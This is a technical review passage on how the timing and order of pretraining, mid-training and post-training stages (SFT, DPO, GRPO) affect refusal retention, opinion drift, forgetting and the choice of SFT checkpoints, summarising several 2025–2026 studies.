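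The code mix also started earliest, so the 1B model trained on about 23 billion tokens of it, compared with 10 billion of maths, 9 billion each of question answering and web text, and 2 billion of instructions. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because similar amounts of maths and question answering had very different effects.

Two further comparisons separate timing from quantity better. In the first, a 160M model whose training data included 20 per cent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards reached a Python loss of 2.134 after SFT. A model switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens had a higher loss, 2.219, even though it trained on about twice as much code. The late switch also caused more forgetting, with a loss on web text of 5.369 against 5.079.

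In the second comparison, runs that introduced code later used a higher share of it to compensate. Starting at 42 billion tokens with 10 per cent code gave better results than starting at 63 billion with 20 per cent, or at 84 billion with 30 per cent. These runs work out to about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the model trained on the least code did best of the three. An 80 per cent share gave the best results of all when it began early, but much worse results than 10 per cent when it began at 105 billion tokens. The tests covered only code, and only models with 70M and 160M parameters.

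Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which followed a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, the rate had fallen to about 8 per cent of its peak by 105 billion tokens. Code seen that late would then have produced much smaller updates than code seen early, whatever the model's capacity to adapt.

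As in EvoLM's mid-training, the learning rate in the experiments on text about AI rose again before the model was trained on the late documents. In these experiments it returned to three-quarters of its pretraining peak, and documents in the last billion tokens changed the base model more than any others. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be conclusive, but they suggest that late text can have a large effect if the learning rate is high enough when the model is trained on it.

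## Checkpoints that test alike but respond differently to further training

When Tice and colleagues added documents about AI to pretraining, tests of the base models showed the effect. An earlier training choice is harder to detect if it doesn't change the results of the tests a developer runs after SFT but does change the effect of the next stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by varying only the last text a model trains on before SFT.

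They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had processed about 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it for another 500 million tokens each, a stretch they call the final window. One branch continued on ordinary web text and another on web text from a different filter, DCLM. A third trained on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The other three trained on writing about how AI should behave, mathematical web pages and synthetic educational text, respectively.

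Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Each branch next went through the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI for general quality. The team ran SFT, DPO and the tests with three seeds.

### Refusal erosion

Since this DPO stage doesn't target safety, any loss of refusals is a side effect. Lu and colleagues measured it on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. If $R_b$ is the share of requests in test $b$ that a model refuses, the refusal erosion of branch $c$ is

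$$E_b(c)=R_b(\text{after SFT})-R_b(\text{after DPO})$$

and its protection is the erosion of the web-text branch minus its own. In the notation of the attribution problem, protection is the interaction between the final window and DPO.

After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2 per cent. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general capability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. The table also includes a branch that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

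| Erosion under DPO (points) | No final window | Web text | Safety text | Protection from safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text branch started slightly lower and ended higher, at about 64 per cent against 57, so no rescaling would remove the interaction. Two-thirds of the average gap comes from XSTest. The figures exclude test prompts that overlap with the sources of the safety text. This mattered mainly for BeaverTails, where 196 of 1,000 prompts overlapped.

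The branches matched only approximately after SFT. An analysis of variance across all six gives $F=3.3$ for refusal at that point ($p \approx 0.04$), so they probably already differed somewhat. DPO raised $F$ to 16.4. Some of the capability tests were also unlikely to distinguish the branches. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the two main branches scored between 25 and 26 per cent after DPO, about what guessing would give.

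The refusal test may have hidden a difference between the SFT checkpoints. Lu and colleagues generated answers greedily, so the test records a model's first choice but not how strongly the model favours it. Suppose one model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and each has only one alternative. Both refuse at first, but if DPO then divides the odds of refusing by $e$, the probabilities fall to 0.77 and 0.36, and only the first still refuses. Comparing these probabilities at the SFT checkpoints would test this explanation.

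Lu and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that DPO hardly changed the safety-text branch. In a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same proportion, about 0.17 per cent per layer. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, since it depends on the probabilities DPO starts from, but this experiment doesn't test it.

### Which text protects, and when

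Neither the DCLM text nor the mathematics gave protection. The writing about AI behaviour contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but had almost no overall effect, which is evidence against the idea that the safety text worked by giving the model practice at refusing. The effect of the synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench, and after DPO the overall refusal rate of its branch did not differ significantly from that of the safety-text branch ($p=0.59$). Protection therefore depends on the content of the final window, but that content may not have to be about safety.

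To test whether position matters, the team trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of DCLM and 500 million tokens of the safety text, in opposite orders.

| Erosion under DPO (points) | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM first, safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first, DCLM last | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The average gap is 15 points. Both branches trained on the same text in the same amounts, so total exposure to safety text can't explain it. The gap is experimental evidence of path dependence, a lasting effect of the order or route of training that current test scores don't show. It could reflect a benefit from ending with safety text, harm from ending with DCLM, or both. On BeaverTails, refusal fell more in the branch that ended with DCLM than in the branch trained only on ordinary web text.

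The three seeds repeat SFT and DPO but not the final window, so chance variation in training that one window could have affected the main result. Two other tests make this less likely, because each trained a new safety window. One was the order test. In the other, the model processed the 219 million unique tokens of safety text once instead of the usual 2.3 times, and that single pass gave most of the protection.

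### Reinforcement learning and a second model

The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues used GRPO instead of DPO. They trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding correct answers. The web-text and safety-text branches reached similar accuracy (59.4 and 58.7 per cent), but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. After training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively. With DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a smaller dataset, refusal fell less and the gap between the branches was only 2.3 points.

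In a replication with Pythia-1B, the web-text branch refused 84.3 per cent of harmful requests after SFT and the safety-text branch refused 79.6 per cent. DPO then lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web-text branch and 10.5 in the safety-text branch. The safety-text branch went from almost 5 points behind to 10 points ahead, which supports the direction of the effect. The replication can't show that models with equal scores diverge, because the two branches' scores already differed before DPO.

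### A smaller share of training and more needless refusals

Protection shrank when the same 500-million-token window came later in pretraining. These figures include the overlapping prompts, so the first one is 9.1 instead of 8.2.

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

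The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the first. In a separate test at 49 billion tokens, a window of 50 million tokens still gave a clear effect, while one of 5 million gave almost none. Lu and colleagues conclude that the size of the effect is determined by the window's length relative to the training before it. But the model also changed between these checkpoints. At 4 trillion tokens, even the web-text branch still refused about 85 per cent of harmful requests after DPO, so there was much less erosion to prevent.

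The protection isn't clearly an improvement in safety, because the behaviour that survived was a general tendency to refuse. The safety-text branch also refused more of the safe or borderline prompts in OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. In one set of longer answers, it retained 13.5 points more refusal than the web-text branch on those prompts and 11.3 points more on OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text also lowered general capability by about 0.9 points, a loss already present before DPO.

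### What this implies for real mid-training

Real mid-training stages are far larger than 500 million tokens. Olmo 3's has 100 billion, but that is 1.7 per cent of the pretraining before it, close to the 1.02 per cent in Lu and colleagues' main experiment. If the effect depends on this share rather than on the number of tokens, mid-training data could well affect how a model responds to later alignment.

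However, a real stage mixes many kinds of text. If safety text made up 1 per cent of a 50-billion-token stage after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, that would be 500 million tokens, the same amount and share as in the test where protection almost vanished. Other training might also follow the safety text before SFT, as in Olmo 3, where 50 billion tokens of long-context training come between mid-training and SFT.

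Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran mid-training at a realistic size, though they changed the optimiser and not the data. They trained an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had already processed 4 trillion tokens for another 50 billion, a share of 1.25 per cent. One version used the standard optimiser, AdamW, and the other used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small shift:

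$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. After SFT on mathematics, the SAM version's scores on general benchmarks had fallen by 31 per cent less than those of the version without SAM. A mid-training stage of this relative size can therefore change how a heavily pretrained model responds to SFT. Whether a realistic change of data would have the same effect on refusals remains untested.

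Watts and colleagues also compared 60M-parameter models with equal pretraining loss, which is a closer match than equal accuracy on a few benchmarks. The models trained with SAM still forgot less.

### Early exposure and what survives fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues followed a behaviour that SFT had taught. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked more generally how the way a model learns a skill affects how well the skill survives. Their pipeline has three stages:

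1. Pretraining on general web text, into which the developer may mix a fraction $\lambda$ of the data for stage 2.
2. Post-training on a smaller dataset, such as text about music, to teach a target skill.
3. Fine-tuning by a later user on something else, such as chemistry.

They measured loss on the stage 2 data immediately after stage 2 and again after stage 3. All the training used fixed text, with no preference optimisation.

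The main models have 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The team tried music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens and tested values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Stage 2 continued until the model stopped improving or had trained on 2 billion tokens. The loss straight after stage 2 was almost the same for every $\lambda$, but after further training on 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models with more early exposure to the music data had kept more of what they had learned about music.

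In that experiment, a higher $\lambda$ also meant more total training on music. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model trained on the music data exactly once. With $\lambda=0.25$, for example, 75 million of the 300 million music tokens go into pretraining and the other 225 million into post-training. Moving data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. The paper puts the best split between the two extremes, but it also reports that retention improved consistently as $\lambda$ rose. An intermediate split therefore seems best mainly for a developer who wants good music performance both before and after the chemistry stage.

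The pattern held when the team varied the settings of both later stages and compared the best attainable combinations of old and new skills. Early exposure gave better combinations in all four 135M pipelines, which used music or instructions in stage 2. At 1B parameters and 20 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure also gave better combinations for music and for Tülu 3, a modern instruction mixture. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining instructions and learning the new task.

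Replay, the more familiar defence against forgetting, here meant mixing 1 per cent general web text into the stage 2 data. In the 135M models, adding replay to early exposure improved retention further. In the 1B models, replay helped preserve general ability but had little effect on retention of the target skill, even at 10 per cent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved retention at 1B, and adding both dropout and replay to early exposure gave the best results.

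### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues base their explanation on a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used to analyse overtraining. Some of its features are active only on the stage 2 data. If such a feature has strength $\beta$ on that data, and the data makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. If pretraining lasts only long enough to learn features with an effective strength above 0.05, a feature with $\beta=2$ is learned only when the stage 2 data makes up more than 2.5 per cent of pretraining.

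Later training can't create features that pretraining didn't learn, as in that analysis but unlike in a real network. Without early exposure, the model can learn the new skill only by altering features that other tasks also use, and later fine-tuning changes those features again. With early exposure, part of the skill is stored in features that the chemistry data never activate.

Some evidence from a larger model fits this explanation. The team fine-tuned the public SFT checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 SFT examples. Among examples the SFT model had predicted equally well, it forgot those already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as less familiar ones. This is a correlation, since the team did not vary the base model's training data.

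These results don't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text had to come last. Feng and colleagues mixed the stage 2 data through pretraining, so some of it came near the end, and then trained on the same kind of data again in stage 2. Lu and colleagues put safety text in a single block and followed it with 500 million tokens of other text. Neither study tested putting data in one early block and then using it again in post-training.

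### The same score from repeated and fresh solutions

Such differences can also arise within post-training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained a 9B Qwen3.5 base model on its own correct solutions to maths problems, with the same number of updates in each version. All training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The scores are accuracy on 221 other maths problems. The "harsher" stage had 20 updates on instructions at three times the learning rate.

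| Training solutions | Before the later stage | After one epoch of everyday instructions | After the harsher stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| The same 579 problems, with a different solution on most visits | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Repeating the same texts made the skill fragile, but repeating only the problems did not. The effect went in the same direction in every maths run, but its size is uncertain because the extra loss in the harsher stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

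The model still had the skill after the harsher stage. Five updates on 160 maths solutions closed 98 per cent of the gap to the model trained on each solution once. Replay also worked, though in a different form from Feng and colleagues'. When the original solutions made up 6.25 per cent of each batch in a gentler later stage, the extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1.

### Detecting the difference in advance

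Matching test scores don't show that two models are in the same state, because a test measures only what the current weights produce. The effect of further training depends on how that output changes when the weights change.

Pretraining loss has the same limitation. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In 1B OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

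Some measurements predict the results of further training better than test scores do. In one set of Llama3-8B-Instruct runs in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, scores after SFT accounted for only 43 per cent of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Across the paper's experiments, loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with a large $k$ were often much better predictors. Sheikh could identify the models trained on repeated solutions before any later stage, because they gave the base model's own solutions a lower probability. But another model, trained without repetition, had moved three-quarters as far from the base model and was not harmed, so this measure can indicate a risk but can't reliably predict harm.

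A more direct test is to run a little of the next stage on each candidate. In one of Feng and colleagues' 1B pipelines, the ranking of the pretraining and post-training recipes did not change after the first 6 per cent of the fine-tuning. Short trials are less reliable for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* cautions that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score.

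## Changing the method and order of post-training

Lu and colleagues varied the earlier training text and kept SFT and DPO the same. The reverse design gives copies of one base model different post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Value Drifts* to find out when a model acquires its opinions. They ran SFT on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using one of two datasets, and then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO.

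SimPO trains on preference pairs, like DPO, but has no reference model. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's.

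The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A model answers every question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Averaging these gives $v_t(T)_s$, the share of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude over a training stage is the change in that share from start to finish:

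$$M_s=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the share comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

SFT changed stances quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72.3 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca, although neither dataset was built to teach opinions. Some of the early jump may come from learning to answer questions, which a base model does unreliably.

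### Preference pairs with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" drift. Their UltraFeedback results below show the changes in support, neutral and opposing shares on three topics.

| | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
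|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

"Minimal" understates several of these changes. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and its 0.18 change on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced. It is more accurate to say that most of the changes are smaller than WildChat's 0.38. An average over 50 questions can also hide opposite shifts that cancel out.

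The team suggests that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take almost the same stance. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained on these pairs twice, swapping the preferred and rejected labels between runs. The table shows how far Llama 3 3B, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the preferred stance on immigration.

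| | Supporting answers preferred | Opposing answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

DPO shifted the model's stance on abortion by 0.84 in one direction and 0.90 in the other. Preference optimisation can therefore overturn stances set by SFT if the chosen and rejected responses express different stances.

The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. DPO ran at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. The reported checks vary the KL penalty, $\beta$ and the margin, but not the learning rate, so the higher rate may explain some of DPO's lead.

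PPO's small effect also depended on the SFT data. When the preference data favoured answers opposing immigration, PPO raised opposition by 0.08 after SFT on WildChat but by 0.37 after SFT on Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the first result, but the paper lists only one penalty strength for PPO, so the penalty alone may not explain the difference. Another possibility is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes, and a model that mostly stays neutral writes few opposing answers to reward. The paper prints identical Alpaca drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, presumably through a copying error, but the contrast holds whichever model they belong to, since Qwen3 4B moved by only 0.01 after WildChat.

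### Small changes in stance, large losses of refusal

These results seem to conflict with the large loss of refusals that Lu and colleagues found after DPO, particularly as both teams used UltraFeedback. But one dataset can contain a strong contrast for one behaviour and almost none for another. If $s_k(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows behaviour $k$, the contrast is

$$c_k=\mathbb{E}\big[s_k(x,y_w)-s_k(x,y_l)\big]$$

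If two answers to a question about immigration both favour more of it, but the preferred one is fuller and more direct, they differ greatly in helpfulness but not in stance. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, so its pairs could easily favour answering over declining while hardly ever favouring one side of a political argument.

The stance test probably measures part of the same change. In the UltraFeedback table, the neutral share fell in all nine cases. GPT-4o was instructed to label an answer neutral if it avoids taking a stance, and when the team examined 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 per cent were refusals. Some of the fall in neutral answers may therefore be a fall in refusals, as in Olmo 3, where fewer refusals accounted for most of the apparent change in values. Counting refusals separately from balanced answers, before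 and after DPO, would show how much of the fall is due to refusals.

Contrast alone doesn't predict the outcome, as shown by the safety pairs that made Olmo less safe. The two teams also used different models and SFT data, so their results are only loosely comparable.

### Five routes through the same opinions

Value Drifts always applied one preference method after SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also varied the order. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. The pairs of groups included Democrats versus Republicans, and college graduates versus people with no more than a high-school education. They trained on half the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and built eleven training mixtures in which the share of answers from the first group, $p$, ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of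 10.

Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then went through five separate training sequences: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Only the last stage of each sequence used an uneven mixture. For GRPO, the software picked the first group's answer with probability $p$ and rewarded samples that matched the picked answer. This makes the stage closer to preference optimisation than to the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

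The agreement score counts only questions where the model's answer matches one of the two majorities:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of model answers that match the first and second groups. The amplification score is $\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p$ when $p$ is above 0.5 and $p-\mathrm{Agr}(p)$ when it is below. If 70 per cent of the training answers come from Democrats, and the model's answers match theirs on 90 questions and Republicans' on 10, agreement is 0.90 and amplification is 0.20, or 20 points.

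The next table averages the published scores over the three pairs of groups. The models had trained on reworded versions of the questions and were tested on the original wording. The averages leave out mixtures of 0, 50 and 100 per cent, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
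| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

DPO followed by GRPO amplified the imbalance least on average, and the reverse order amplified it about three times as much. GRPO alone was second lowest on average, but on Qwen3 it amplified the imbalance less than DPO followed by GRPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates a model's probability on so few answers that GRPO's eight samples tend to agree, which leaves GRPO little training signal. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it doesn't lose its signal this way when it comes last.

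Part of the amplification comes from the scoring method, which records only the model's most likely option. A model that had learned a 70/30 mixture perfectly would give the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 every time, but the test would record that answer 100% of the time, which is the maximum amplification for that mixture, 30 points. When the team used the full probabilities instead, all five paths still amplified the imbalance, but by less. The SFT score fell most, and the ranking of the paths can change with the scoring method.

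Amplification also occurred mostly on questions covered in training. On the other half, the models moved towards the larger group, but usually by less than the mixture would suggest. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering brought agreement on the covered questions close to the training mixture.

### What a later stage can undo

In another experiment, the team started from eleven Llama checkpoints. SFT on different mixtures had left their answers ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT brought each model to agree equally with both parties when each party's share of the examples was somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach the same balance.

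The two losses lead to this difference. With two possible answers, SFT, like pretraining, reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, wherever the model began. DPO reaches its lowest loss when

$$\beta\,\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that prefer the first answer and $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of that answer relative to the reference model. With an even mixture the right side is zero, so the ideal model keeps its old preference exactly. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in this experiment, a model that favours one answer by 1,000 to 1 returns to even odds only if about 67 per cent of the pairs prefer the other.

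The same equation also explains amplification. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first is preferred in 60 per cent of pairs, the log-odds rise by $0.405/0.1=4.05$, making the first answer about 58 times as likely as the second. A short training run may stop well before it reaches this ratio. The SFT stage also had a learning rate forty times that of DPO and GRPO, which would have helped it overwrite an earlier preference.

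Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. With DPO first, four of the eleven Llama checkpoints, five Qwen3 checkpoints and eight OLMo 2 checkpoints couldn't reach balanced agreement with any final mixture. With GRPO first, the numbers were three, seven and none. When only DPO or only GRPO followed SFT, at most two checkpoints per model failed. However, the middle stage used the same lopsided mixture as the first SFT, so the longer paths reinforced the old preference twice before the final stage, which was meant to remove it.

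A corrected preference could also be easy to reverse. The team took Llama models that sided with Democrats and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. Among models that had gone through three stages, this flipped 28 per cent of the Democratic answers if the model had sided with Democrats since its first SFT, and 83 per cent if it had first sided with Republicans and later stages had changed that. Agreement scores, like the refusal rates in Lu and colleagues' experiment, may therefore not show how a model will respond to more training.

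### When the rules change after training

Opinions have no correct answers, so these experiments can't show which method teaches a skill that carries over to new conditions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this using two tasks with adjustable rules.

In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version. In V-IRL, a street navigation task, the model first learns to give directions such as "north" and "southeast", and then has to use "left" and "slightly right" instead. Each prompt includes the current rule. Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

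The team started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and gave it some SFT before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used PPO and a program that checked each attempt and let the model revise it. The table shows performance under the changed rules, measured by solved hands in the card game and correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting score | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
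| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. Reinforcement learning also generalised better to visual changes, such as testing on red suits after training on black ones. However, the gains in the card game are small, and the large gap in navigation comes more from the collapse in scores under SFT than from gains under reinforcement learning.

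That collapse may reflect a failure to follow the prompt more than a lack of spatial skill. Every SFT example used compass directions, so the model could fit them all while ignoring the sentence that states the rule. If it then answers "north" when only "left" or "right" counts, it scores zero on that step even if north is the correct direction. If the rule had varied across demonstrations, the model would have needed that sentence to fit them.

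*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, looks for the cause in the training data and filters SFT data to narrow the gap. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, SFT on well-chosen labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which also fits an explanation based on data. "SFT memorises" is therefore a fair summary of training on demonstrations that all follow one rule, but it is doubtful as a general claim about the algorithm.

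Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning achieved its gains only after initial SFT had stabilised the format of the model's answers, a role for SFT that the paper's title leaves out. EvoLM's results on unfamiliar tasks were best with a small share of SFT, which likewise suggests that some SFT helps.

### Choosing an SFT checkpoint for reinforcement learning

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* studied hundreds of models trained on mathematics with SFT and then GRPO. It found that if SFT mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, an SFT checkpoint's test score before that stage may be a poor basis for choosing it. The paper also shows when the score is misleading.

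The relationship between scores before and after reinforcement learning varied with the base model. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, more SFT examples raised both scores. For Qwen3-4B, they raised the SFT score substantially but left the final score unchanged. Repeating the same examples for more epochs made Qwen3's final score worse, although its SFT score stayed far above the base model's. Training Mistral on the shortest solutions improved its SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after GRPO. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn and may teach it little.

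A hypothetical example shows why pass@64 predicts the final score better than ordinary accuracy (pass@1). Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 40 per cent of attempts. A has the higher pass@1, at 50 per cent against 40, but GRPO gets no signal from it because its answers to any given problem are either all right or all wrong. B gives a mixture of right and wrong answers on every problem, so GRPO can learn from all of them. Pass@64 reflects this difference, at nearly 100 per cent for B and still 50 for A.

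The table gives rank correlations between each measure after SFT and the final score after GRPO, where 1 means an identical ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
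| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't rank models trained on different kinds of examples, because some models will have trained on text closer to the held-out set. It works for choosing the number of epochs, where a rising loss is a sign of overfitting that the accuracy score doesn't show. Pass@64 works in both cases but takes a lot of compute, as the team sampled 256 answers per problem to estimate it.

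Ordinary accuracy after SFT still had a correlation of about 0.7 or more with the final scores in these experiments, so a high SFT score is a weak guide but still of some use. The final scores are the best found over at least four GRPO runs and several checkpoints per recipe, so they reflect what a developer could reach with some searching. A single run might rank the recipes differently. Qwen3 is missing from the table because its final scores were too close together to rank.

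All of this concerns GRPO on maths problems. Pass@64 requires a program to check whether answers are correct, so it has no direct equivalent for DPO on human preferences. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* leaves predicting DPO results to later work.
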